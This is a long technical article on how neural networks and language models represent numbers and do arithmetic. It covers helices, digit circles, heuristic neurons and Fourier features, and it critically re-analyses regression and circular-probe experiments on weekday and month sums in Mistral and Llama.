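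$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. Other circles have to compensate. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left in its embedding, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

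The two methods can't be distinguished by plotting the embeddings, because both networks' embeddings form almost perfect circles. Zhong and colleagues instead kept only one circle at a time in the second network and compared its output scores with each formula. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have taken 75% as decent support for the wrong algorithm.

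Small transformers don't always form circles either. Across a range of settings, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by a strict criterion. With two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract method that these different circuits might share.

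### A line and four circles

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, where sums are a small part of the data. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that these models also use periodic components to add. Its main example was GPT-2-XL after further training on arithmetic. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the MLP layers use low-frequency components to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers use high-frequency ones to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is even.

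Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without such training: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer, the strongest fast waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. (The wave of period 2 is sensitive to the sample and disappeared when they added one more number.) For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

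$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

*C* is a matrix with one column per function, fitted by linear regression after PCA reduces the hidden states to 100 dimensions. A line plus one circle traces a helix, like a spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. They added the period of 100 because that wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. (The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions do anything.)

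On this helix, 37 and 47 share their positions on the three small circles and are 36 degrees apart on the large one. The numbers 37 and 38 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the large circle but sit on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. The small circles separate nearby numbers, and the large circle and the line give the approximate size. To add 37 and 45, a model could add their angles on each circle separately. The circle of period 10 would give a last digit of 2, and the circle of period 100 would give 82. The line would distinguish 82 from 182.

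A model that represented numbers only as positions along a line would have to place them extremely precisely to add them correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

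### Patching in the helix

One-hot functions would fit the hidden states for a hundred numbers perfectly, just as they would for seven days, so a fair test has to limit the number of functions. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared forms with equal numbers of parameters. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the hidden state there with the fitted state for *a*, and measured how much the score of the correct answer, *a* + *b*, increased. For comparison they patched in the full hidden state, its first nine principal components, circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. They repeated the experiment on other tasks. The table gives GPT-J's largest increase at any layer for each form, as a percentage of the largest increase from the full state:

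| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix comes closest to matching the effect of the full hidden state. Most of its effect comes from the circles, since dropping the line reduces the effect only slightly. The fit also worked on numbers left out of the regression, and shuffling the numbers before fitting eliminated the effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state, which is good evidence that the model uses those dimensions to add.

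PCA does better than the helix on three of the other tasks, so the hidden states must contain useful information that the helix doesn't capture. For division by 5, the helix does no better than the polynomial.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at the last token, where GPT-J produces its answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for *a* + *b* outperformed 27 principal components. They found that a few attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores. They call this the clock algorithm.

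Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two inputs and for their sum, but couldn't isolate the central step, the multiplication that should connect them. A pizza-style calculation would also start with circles for *a* and *b* and produce one for *a* + *b*, so finding these representations doesn't establish how the model computes the sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum has a weaker effect than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm.

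GPT-J's mistakes fit this account quite well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. The output scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so wrong answers with the right last digit also score highly. The scores slope slightly downwards, which favours smaller numbers. This explains the errors of −10 better than a failure to carry does, since they were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

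Similar waves appear in other models too. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found them across the layers of six models from three families, with the numbers embedded in ordinary sentences. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes built from waves to decode number embeddings almost perfectly in several models, but OLMo 2 32B deviated from the pattern.

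### A circle for each digit

Arithmetic errors also led Levy and Geva (2025) to circular representations of numbers, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. When the correct sum is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. If it stored each number as a slightly noisy quantity, most of its wrong answers should be very close to the correct one.

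A separate probe for each digit maps the hidden state to two coordinates, which should match cos(2π*d*/10) and sin(2π*d*/10) for digit *d*, so the angle of the point gives the digit. On numbers not used for training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In base 5 the figures were 67% and 72%, and in every other small base they were 16% or lower. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Llama has one token for each number up to 999, whereas Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the result doesn't depend on digits being separate tokens.

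The circle for the last digit is the same as the helix's circle of period 10. The circles for the tens digit and for period 100 differ slightly. The tens circle puts 30 through 39 at the same point and then jumps 36 degrees to 40, while the circle of period 100 advances 3.6 degrees with each number. A probe trained for one would probably work fairly well on the other, so high accuracy alone can't show which one the model has.

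Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses the digit circles. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Flipping the 7 should turn it into a 2 and make the model answer 325. The model gave the exact intended answer 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and gave either that answer or one close to it about half the time. An intervention along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but far less reliably than 91% probe accuracy might suggest. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other copies of the number, or may have moved some of the information to the last token before layer 3.

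### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic in language models into work that finds algorithms and work that finds heuristics. The main work on heuristics is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual MLP neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. They concluded that the models solve arithmetic with many small, separate rules.

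One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule, counting a match when the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron.

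They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts. This is evidence that the neurons' labels are at least partly correct.

This doesn't clearly contradict the helix. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle of period 2, and one that responds to a range could be reading the line and the circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with straight lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and kept about 75% of the performance. The knockouts don't settle the question either, because in a clock, a neuron tuned to sums ending in 3 would also matter most for those sums. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as a real but partial explanation. Researchers on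 the two sides largely agree about which patterns are present, but disagree about whether the neurons that read them amount to one general procedure.

Such a procedure would need a component for the sum, and not every model seems to have one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) probed a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained further on arithmetic. At the answer position, a linear probe could recover the last digits of both operands but could barely recover the last digit of their sum.

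Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested the shapes more strictly in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. They looked at the "=" token in addition and multiplication problems. For each quantity, such as a carry or a last digit, they tested whether it can be decoded, what shape its values form, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the answer depends on it. Wherever the evidence strongly favoured one shape, it was either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a torus, which combines two circles, so the results refine the helix account more than they contradict it.

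The third test, in which Kumar and colleagues removed related quantities from the hidden states, was much harder to pass. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may be detecting the product 21. After the removal, the evidence for the shape strengthened in only 19% of 1,330 cases. The researchers counted the other 81% as inherited, which includes any shape that is just the sum of the components for related quantities. Only 46 cases passed all four tests. That count is conservative because a case had to clear a threshold in every test, and it depends on which related quantities the researchers listed beforehand. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as the others, so a component can matter to the output even when researchers have mislabeled it.

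### Where the periods come from

The periods 2, 5 and 10 appear even without any learned arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at these periods in the number embeddings of every model it examined, including older word vectors. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because round numbers are more common.

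A peak shows that the average embedding varies with the last digit, but researchers and later layers may still be unable to read the last digit of a particular number. Suppose an embedding is a single value, the last digit plus the tens digit. The average for numbers ending in 7 is one higher than for numbers ending in 6, which contributes to a clear signal at period 10. But 28, 37 and 46 all have the value 10, so the last digit can't be recovered from the value. If the tens digit counted for only a hundredth as much, the averages would still be one apart, and the last digit would be easy to read. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that no linear probe can beat chance without power at a period or its harmonics, but that with any amount of power, the best probe may still be barely better than chance.

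This happens in practice. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and probed each one for a number's last digit, scoring the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored about 0, even though its Fourier peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. A Fourier plot is therefore weak evidence by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case is much stronger because they used the plot only to choose periods and then tested the fit by patching.

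When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks stayed but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they swapped sequences of numbers between passages, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words, the transformer's score dropped from 85 to 29. With a context of only two tokens, the score was 41. The peaks therefore need only the frequencies of numbers, while the readable last digit comes from how numbers occur with words and with each other.

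Training on addition alone can also produce circles, depending on how the text is split into tokens. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums of up to nine digits, with three digits per token, each output token had to be a sum modulo 1,000, and last digits became almost perfectly readable. When every number fitted into one token, the network did not have to calculate remainders, and the result varied with the random seed and the training method. Changing the number base from 10 to 15 changed the readable periods from 2, 5 and 10 to 3, 5 and 15.

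In the models trained on ordinary text, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance. A number's embedding therefore has no ready-made circle with period 7 for adding weekdays, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B adds in base 10 and then converts the result to a day.

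## Weekday and month sums: explaining hidden states by regression

Adding days or months is modular arithmetic in everyday words. Engels and colleagues used two prompts for it:

- "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is"
- "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is"

Pairing the seven starting days with the numbers one to seven gives 49 weekday prompts, and pairing the twelve months with the numbers one to twelve gives 144 month prompts. An answer counted as right if the correct day or month scored highest among the days or months.

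| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

*Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024) uses a stricter measure, counting an answer as correct only if the right day also outscores every other token. By this measure, GPT-2 gets nothing right, because it continues the sentence with words like "a" or "the". Mistral and Llama fail almost completely when the same sums are written in mathematical notation, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

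The two larger models make very different mistakes on weekdays. Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers, 13 are one day too early. It misses all seven prompts that add seven days, where the answer is the starting day. Llama's 20 wrong answers are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. It answers "Tuesday" for all six sums that add one to six days to Thursday, and so gets one of them right. These errors complicate the analysis below, which labels each prompt with the correct answer γ rather than the model's answer.

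### Regress, look, and regress again

Engels and colleagues first used patching to find where the model might represent γ. They took 40 pairs of prompts. The prompts in half the pairs differed only in α, and those in the other half only in β. They copied the output of one layer at one token from the first prompt's run into the second's, and measured how far the scores moved towards the first prompt's answer. MLP layers mattered first at the tokens for α and β. Attention layers then carried information to the last token, with α arriving at about layers 15 to 17, and after that MLP layers mattered at the last token. So if the model represents γ, it should do so at the last token, in the second half of the network.

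Patching can't show what form γ takes there. For that they used explanation via regression (EVR), which Liao devised. It was in the main text of the May 2024 version of the paper. The final version, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, has it in an appendix. The procedure is a loop:

1. Choose some explanation functions, such as the one-hot functions of α and β.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the hidden states at one layer from these functions, and note R².
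3. Subtract the predictions, which leaves a residual vector for each prompt.
4. Run PCA on the residuals and use the first three components as amounts of red, green and blue. Colour a grid with these mixtures, with one row for each α and one column for each β.
5. Look for a pattern. Horizontal stripes mean that the residual depends on α, and vertical stripes mean that it depends on β. Diagonal stripes point to γ, because moving one day later and adding one day fewer gives the same answer.
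6. Add a function that would produce the pattern, and go back to step 2 until little variance remains.

With one-hot functions of α and β, the first pass is the same two-way split that earlier separated position from text, except that the factors are the starting day and the number. The regression also fits a vector of coefficients for each function, which is the direction in which the hidden state changes when that function increases. The output is a sum of named components, each with an explicit vector.

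### The circle that PCA misses

The first principal components of Mistral's layer 25 hidden states show no obvious pattern in γ. Engels and colleagues regressed these states on the one-hot functions of α and β, ran PCA on the residuals and plotted the first two components. The 49 points formed a clear circle, with the answers in order around it.

An invented example shows how a circle can hide like this. Suppose a hidden state has six coordinates and contains three circles in separate planes, with radius 3 for α, radius 2 for β and radius 1 for γ. For "Two days from Monday", α is 0, β is 2 and γ is 2, so the circle functions from the earlier table give

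$$h = (\underbrace{3.00,\ 0.00}_{\alpha},\ \underbrace{-0.45,\ 1.95}_{\beta},\ \underbrace{-0.22,\ 0.97}_{\gamma})$$

Across the 49 prompts, each circle's share of the variance is proportional to its squared radius: 9/14 for α, 4/14 for β and 1/14, or about 7%, for γ. The first two principal components therefore show the circle for α, and the next two the circle for β. If we plot the first two and colour the points by answer, we see seven spots, each containing all seven colours. The circle for γ appears only in the fifth and sixth components, where few people would look. In a real hidden state with thousands of dimensions, other parts of the hidden state may also overlap with it there.

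The averages remove the two large circles exactly, because of how the answers are arranged:

| α \ β | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon |
| Tuesday | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue |
| Wednesday | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed |
| Thursday | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu |
| Friday | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
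| Saturday | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
| Sunday | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |

Every row and every column contains each answer once, and seven points spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero. Averaging the Monday row therefore cancels the β and γ circles and leaves (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The average of the column for two days is (0, 0, −0.45, 1.95, 0, 0). Subtracting both averages from *h* leaves (0, 0, 0, 0, −0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday's position on the γ circle. The same happens for all 49 prompts, so the residuals contain only the γ circle.

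The γ circle is therefore entirely interaction, but only because the grid is complete. If some prompts were missing, the averages would include part of the circle.

The planes in the example are perpendicular, but they don't have to be. The regression compares prompts with one another and assumes nothing about directions. It would recover the γ circle even if that circle lay in the same plane as the α circle, where no two-dimensional view could separate them.

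### Allowing for chance

To judge an R², we need to know what random data would give. The 49 values have 48 degrees of freedom around their mean. The seven one-hot functions of α account for six of these, because the seven always add up to 1, and those of β account for another six. Regressing random hidden states on α and β would therefore give an R² of about 12/48, or 25%. Adding the one-hot functions of γ would raise it to about 18/48, or 37.5%. For months, the corresponding levels are 22/143 and 33/143, or 15% and 23%.

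The 36 remaining ways to vary are all interactions. On this grid they form 18 circles, including those for α + β (which is γ), α − β and 2α + β. If the residuals were noise, each circle would hold about 1/18 of the leftover variance, or 5.6%. In Mistral at layer 25, α and β leave 18.1% of the variance unexplained, and the γ circle accounts for 9.3 percentage points of this, or 51% of the leftover variance. Choosing the pattern after looking at the residuals favours larger circles, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

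### Mistral, layer by layer

Liao gives R² for the last token at each layer from 17 to 29. These are some of the values for Mistral, as percentages of the variance:

| Layer | α and β, one-hot | Added by the γ circle | Added by a circle for α − β | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 96.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 21 | 91.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 23 | 87.3 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 81.9 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
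| 26 | 78.4 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 9.0 |

At layers 19 and 23, the fit also includes separate functions for the starting day when β is 1, so the last column isn't fully comparable between rows. Liao added these functions because prompts asking for the next day differed from the rest in the residual plots at several layers.

At layer 17, α and β explain 94.0% of the variance, and Liao added nothing else. The γ circle first appears at layer 19 and then grows. On the weekday token, by contrast, α and β explain 95 to 98% of the variance at every layer from 17 to 29. γ hardly shows up there, so it must first appear on the last token.

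The circle for α − β is odd at first sight, since nobody asked for the difference. Multiplication offers a possible explanation:

$$\cos x \cos y = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(x+y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(x-y)$$

A neuron that roughly multiplied a coordinate of α by a coordinate of β would produce the sum and the difference in equal amounts. At layer 19, the circles for the sum and the difference contribute equally, and by layer 25 the circle for the sum contributes almost four times as much as the other. We would expect this if early neurons multiplied the coordinates and later ones kept the sum, but the regression alone can't confirm it.

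Engels and colleagues suggest that the γ circle may come from the clock or pizza algorithm. Liao looked for a small set of MLP neurons that rotates the α circle but did not find one. Many neurons had a large effect on the directions that encode γ, so if there is a clock, it is probably spread over many of them. A circle in late layers also has a simpler explanation. The model's final matrix scores each day by comparing the hidden state with a vector for that day. If those seven vectors lie in order around a circle, any method of finding the answer, even a lookup table with 49 entries, would produce a γ circle just before the output.

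The figures help to decide between a circle and seven unrelated directions. One-hot functions of γ are equivalent to three circles, in which the week goes round once, twice or three times. If the seven answers had directions of equal length at right angles to each other, each circle would hold a third of the γ component. At layer 25 the first circle holds 9.3 points, and 6.3 points remain unexplained after the α − β circle. Even if all 6.3 belonged to γ, the first circle would hold about 60% of the γ component. From layer 27 on, Liao used the one-hot functions of γ instead of the circle, and they add 15 to 18 points. A single circle may no longer be enough there, because the hidden state has to raise the score of one day above those of its neighbours.

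### Months in Llama

Llama's month sums are a cleaner case because the model gets all but one of them right, but they also need more functions. The table shows Liao's decomposition at layer 25, with the functions in the order they were added. The last column shows how much each set would have added to the explained variance if the variance still unexplained at that step had been noise.

| Functions | Independent functions added | Variance added (%) | Expected from noise (%) |
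|---|---|---|---|
| γ circle | 2 | 25.5 | 1.4 |
| β, one-hot | 11 | 22.7 | 5.8 |
| γ odd or even | 1 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| 2γ circle | 2 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| α, one-hot | 11 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| α + β, one-hot | 16 | 14.5 | 3.3 |

Functions of the answer γ alone account for at least 41% of the variance here, compared with 23% for the input β and 13% for the input α. The γ component contains a circle and two additional functions. The first is a 2γ circle, which goes round twice a year and so puts January and July at the same point. The second is an odd-or-even function, which alternates from month to month. With these additions, the component separates neighbouring months better than a single circle would, much as extra frequencies did for the small networks that add modulo 113.

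The last set of functions seems to be the sum before wrapping round, from 1 to 23. It would distinguish "one month from January" from "four months from October", even though both lead to February. If Llama stored this unwrapped sum, that would suggest that it adds first and converts to a month afterwards. Later work on Llama 3.1 8B also suggests this order. But the regression doesn't establish that Llama stores the unwrapped sum, because six of the 16 independent functions that this set adds depend only on γ. The earlier steps had used just five of the 11 functions that γ allows. Fitting all 11 first and then adding the unwrapped sum would show how much of the 14.5 points depends on wrapping.

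How much this last set adds depends on when it enters the regression. The three sets of one-hot functions for α, β and γ don't correlate with each other on a complete grid, so each adds the same amount regardless of order.

### Do the MLP layers compute the answer?

Engels and colleagues used EVR again to test which kind of layer computes γ. An attention head might copy γ from an earlier token or compute it directly. For each model and task, they picked the ten attention heads with the largest patching effect at the last token, and regressed each head's output on one-hot functions of α and β, with and without γ. They report that adding γ barely improves the fit before layer 25. The last token already contains γ by then, so they conclude that the MLP layers compute it.

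Two of the four lists of heads probably have their labels swapped. The Mistral weekday list shares six heads with the Llama month list, and the Llama weekday list shares seven with the Mistral month list, but lists labelled with the same model share none. Each model has about a thousand heads, so this pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Other work suggests that the weekday labels may be wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that heads 15.13 (layer 15, head 13) and 16.21 (layer 16, head 21) carry the two numbers to the last token when Llama 3 8B does ordinary arithmetic, and *All for One* (2025) found the same pair. Both heads appear in the weekday list labelled Mistral. Because the labels are in doubt, the table below gives the task but not the model. Its last column shows the R² we would expect after adding γ if the variance that α and β leave unexplained were noise. In that case,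 γ would account for one sixth of the unexplained variance for weekdays and one eleventh for months.

| Task | Layer.head | R² with α and β | R² with γ added | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 15.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weekdays | 21.26 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Weekdays | 22.15 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Weekdays | 28.18 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Months | 15.13 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
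| Months | 19.4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Months | 21.24 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Months | 25.14 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Months | 28.18 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The baseline explains some apparent exceptions to the conclusion. Head 21.26 gains 0.10 when γ is added, but noise would have added 0.08. In the month task, head 15.13 gains nothing from γ, which is less than it would gain from noise, so its unexplained 38% must have some structure unrelated to γ.

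Head 19.4 fits the conclusion badly. Its R² rises from 0.40 to 0.66 at layer 19, well before layer 25, and the rise is about five times what noise would explain. Head 21.24 also fits badly, but less so. These heads may read γ from the last token itself, after earlier MLP layers have begun to compute it. Alternatively, attention may do part of the calculation, since it can multiply, as it does in the small clock networks.

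A third possibility is that these heads carry something other than the answer. Number the months from 0 to 11, and let *w* be 1 if the sum runs past December and 0 otherwise. Then α + β = γ + 12*w*, so

$$w = \frac{\alpha + \beta - \gamma}{12}$$

If a head signaled only whether the year had changed (a carry), regression on α and β would explain exactly two thirds of its variance, and adding γ would explain all of it, even though the head doesn't encode which month is the answer. A rise in R² after adding γ can therefore come from a carry. A carry can't fully explain the hidden states at layer 25, because their plot shows a circle and a carry varies along a single direction. Engels and colleagues give no such plots for the heads.

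*All for One* provides better evidence that attention does little of the calculation, though only for ordinary arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, it replaced each token's hidden state after the first 15 layers with an average over prompts that had the same token in the same position, so the hidden state for one number contained no information about the others. The last token could attend to all the other tokens for the next two layers, and after that only to itself and the beginning-of-text token. This restricted model still got 99.5% of the answers that the full model gets right on sums of three numbers, and 85% on sums of two.

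After those two layers, attention at the last token could do little more than pass on what was already there, so most of the addition must happen in the MLP layers. The restricted model failed almost completely on short word problems, scoring 0.5% on addition. Calendar prompts are also phrased in words, so the result may not apply to them.

The late heads probably help output an answer that already exists. *All for One* reports that in Llama 3 8B, 28.18 and 26.3 are the only heads whose outputs consistently predict the correct result, and that the result first appears in the outputs of earlier MLP layers. This matches the large rise for head 28.18 in both calendar tasks.

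### What a good fit leaves open

The final version of the paper goes too far in stating that once the chosen functions explain most of the variance, they make up everything the hidden state represents. In Mistral at layer 19, α and β explain 96.3% of the variance. A researcher who stopped there would have missed the γ circle, which explains half a percentage point of the variance and is where the answer is starting to form.

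Engels and colleagues also write that the regression shows what a linear probe can and can't extract. But Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the hidden states for 49 prompts are almost certain to be linearly independent. Some linear probe will then exactly reproduce any labels we attach to the prompts, even random ones. We can't tell from an R² computed on the fitted prompts whether a probe also works on new ones, which is the interesting question.

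The label γ causes a different problem because it stands for the correct answer, and Mistral gets 18 of the weekday sums wrong and Llama 20. If each model's hidden state contained a perfect circle for the answer the model gives, the published errors imply that the circle functions of the correct answer would capture about 65% of that component in Mistral and only about 38% in Llama. The share is higher in Mistral because most of its mistakes land on the neighbouring day. The γ circle in Mistral could therefore be an approximation of a circle for the model's own answer. Repeating the regression with the model's answers in place of γ would test this, and the paper's list of errors already contains the necessary data.

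The choice of functions also depends on what a person notices in a coloured grid. The colours show only three components of the residual, and a pattern spread thinly over many directions would look like noise. Instead of looking for stripes, we could fit all 18 interaction circles on a complete weekday grid and rank them by size. This would also show whether the circles for γ and α − β are the two largest.

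All the prompts for a task also share one wording. Whatever they have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a day of the week, goes into the overall mean, where the regression can't analyse it. A component that looks like "the starting day" might be specific to sentences of the form "Two days from Monday is". A simple check would be to fit the directions on this wording and test them on "Monday plus two days is".

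Engels and colleagues did not intervene on the γ circle either. They intervened on the circle for α on the weekday token, many layers earlier.

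## Moving the weekday along its circle: what interventions show

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B add using the circle of starting days at the weekday token. They moved the day to a different point on the circle and checked whether the answer changed to match.

### The circular probe

The method works on the hidden states at the weekday token after one chosen layer, with one hidden state for each of the 49 prompts:

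1. Run PCA and keep five coordinates for each hidden state *h*. Written as a matrix product, these are *Wh*. With only five coordinates, a probe can no longer fit almost any labels on 49 prompts.
2. Fit a circular probe, a matrix *P* with two rows, so that *PWh* comes as close as possible to circle(α), the circle functions of the starting day.
3. Choose a new day α′ and replace the hidden state with

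$$h^{*} = \bar{h} + W^{\top}P^{+}\left(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{h}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state over all prompts, and $P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of *P*, converts a point in the plane of the circle back into five coordinates. (The printed formula subtracts $\bar{h}$ itself, a vector with thousands of entries, from a point with two, so it presumably means the projection $PW\bar{h}$.)

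Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates. The first two hold a weekday circle of radius 2, and the third holds something else, with an average of 5. A Monday prompt has the state (2, 0, 6). The probe halves the first two coordinates and ignores the third, so its weekday circle has radius 1, with Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Editing the state to Thursday gives (−1.80, 0.87, 5). This moves the first two coordinates to Thursday's position, but it also replaces the prompt's own third coordinate, 6, with the average, 5.

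The original hidden state doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so every prompt gets the same vector for Thursday, and the experiment needs only seven vectors per layer. None of them comes from a run on a real Thursday prompt.

Engels and colleagues tried the six other days on each of the 49 prompts, for a total of 294 edits, and made 1,584 edits for months in the same way. For each edit, they subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score. If the edit changes Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday is", a negative difference means that "Saturday" scores higher than "Wednesday".

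For comparison, they also patched in the whole hidden state from a run on a prompt with the new day, which is roughly the most that an edit to this token could achieve. In the early layers of both models, the circle edit had almost the same effect as the full patch, most clearly for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, once attention had copied the day to the last token.

The measure is lenient. Because the edited vector doesn't depend on the original day, the average difference roughly measures how far the new answer leads the average of the other six days. It could be clearly negative even if a neighbour of the right day ranked first.

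### Other angles and other radii

Engels and colleagues then moved the point to positions that no day had occupied. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles and 21 radii, from 0 (the centre) to 2 (twice the usual distance), and recorded which day scored highest as the answer. They concluded that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

The sweep goes further than the first experiment, which tested only the seven points where the probe places a day. It suggests that later layers respond to the point's direction from the centre. But the top-scoring answer has to be one of seven days, so it must switch abruptly from one day to another as the point turns. The sweep therefore can't show whether the positions between two days represent anything in the model.

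### A plane from a sparse autoencoder

The probe is fitted to 49 very similar sentences, and its plane might be peculiar to them. Engels and colleagues also had a second plane, which they had found in a sparse autoencoder trained on over a billion tokens of general text. Hidden states from the weekday prompts form a circle in this plane too, so they fitted a circular probe inside it and repeated the edits in Mistral:

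| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Score difference at layer 8 | Score difference at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the top five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| In the autoencoder's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer over the old one, and −2.01 to odds of about 7 to 1. If an edit merely erased the day, we would expect a value near 0, since neither answer would have an advantage. The ordinary probe does slightly better than the autoencoder's plane at the probe's own layer, but only the plane also works two layers earlier.

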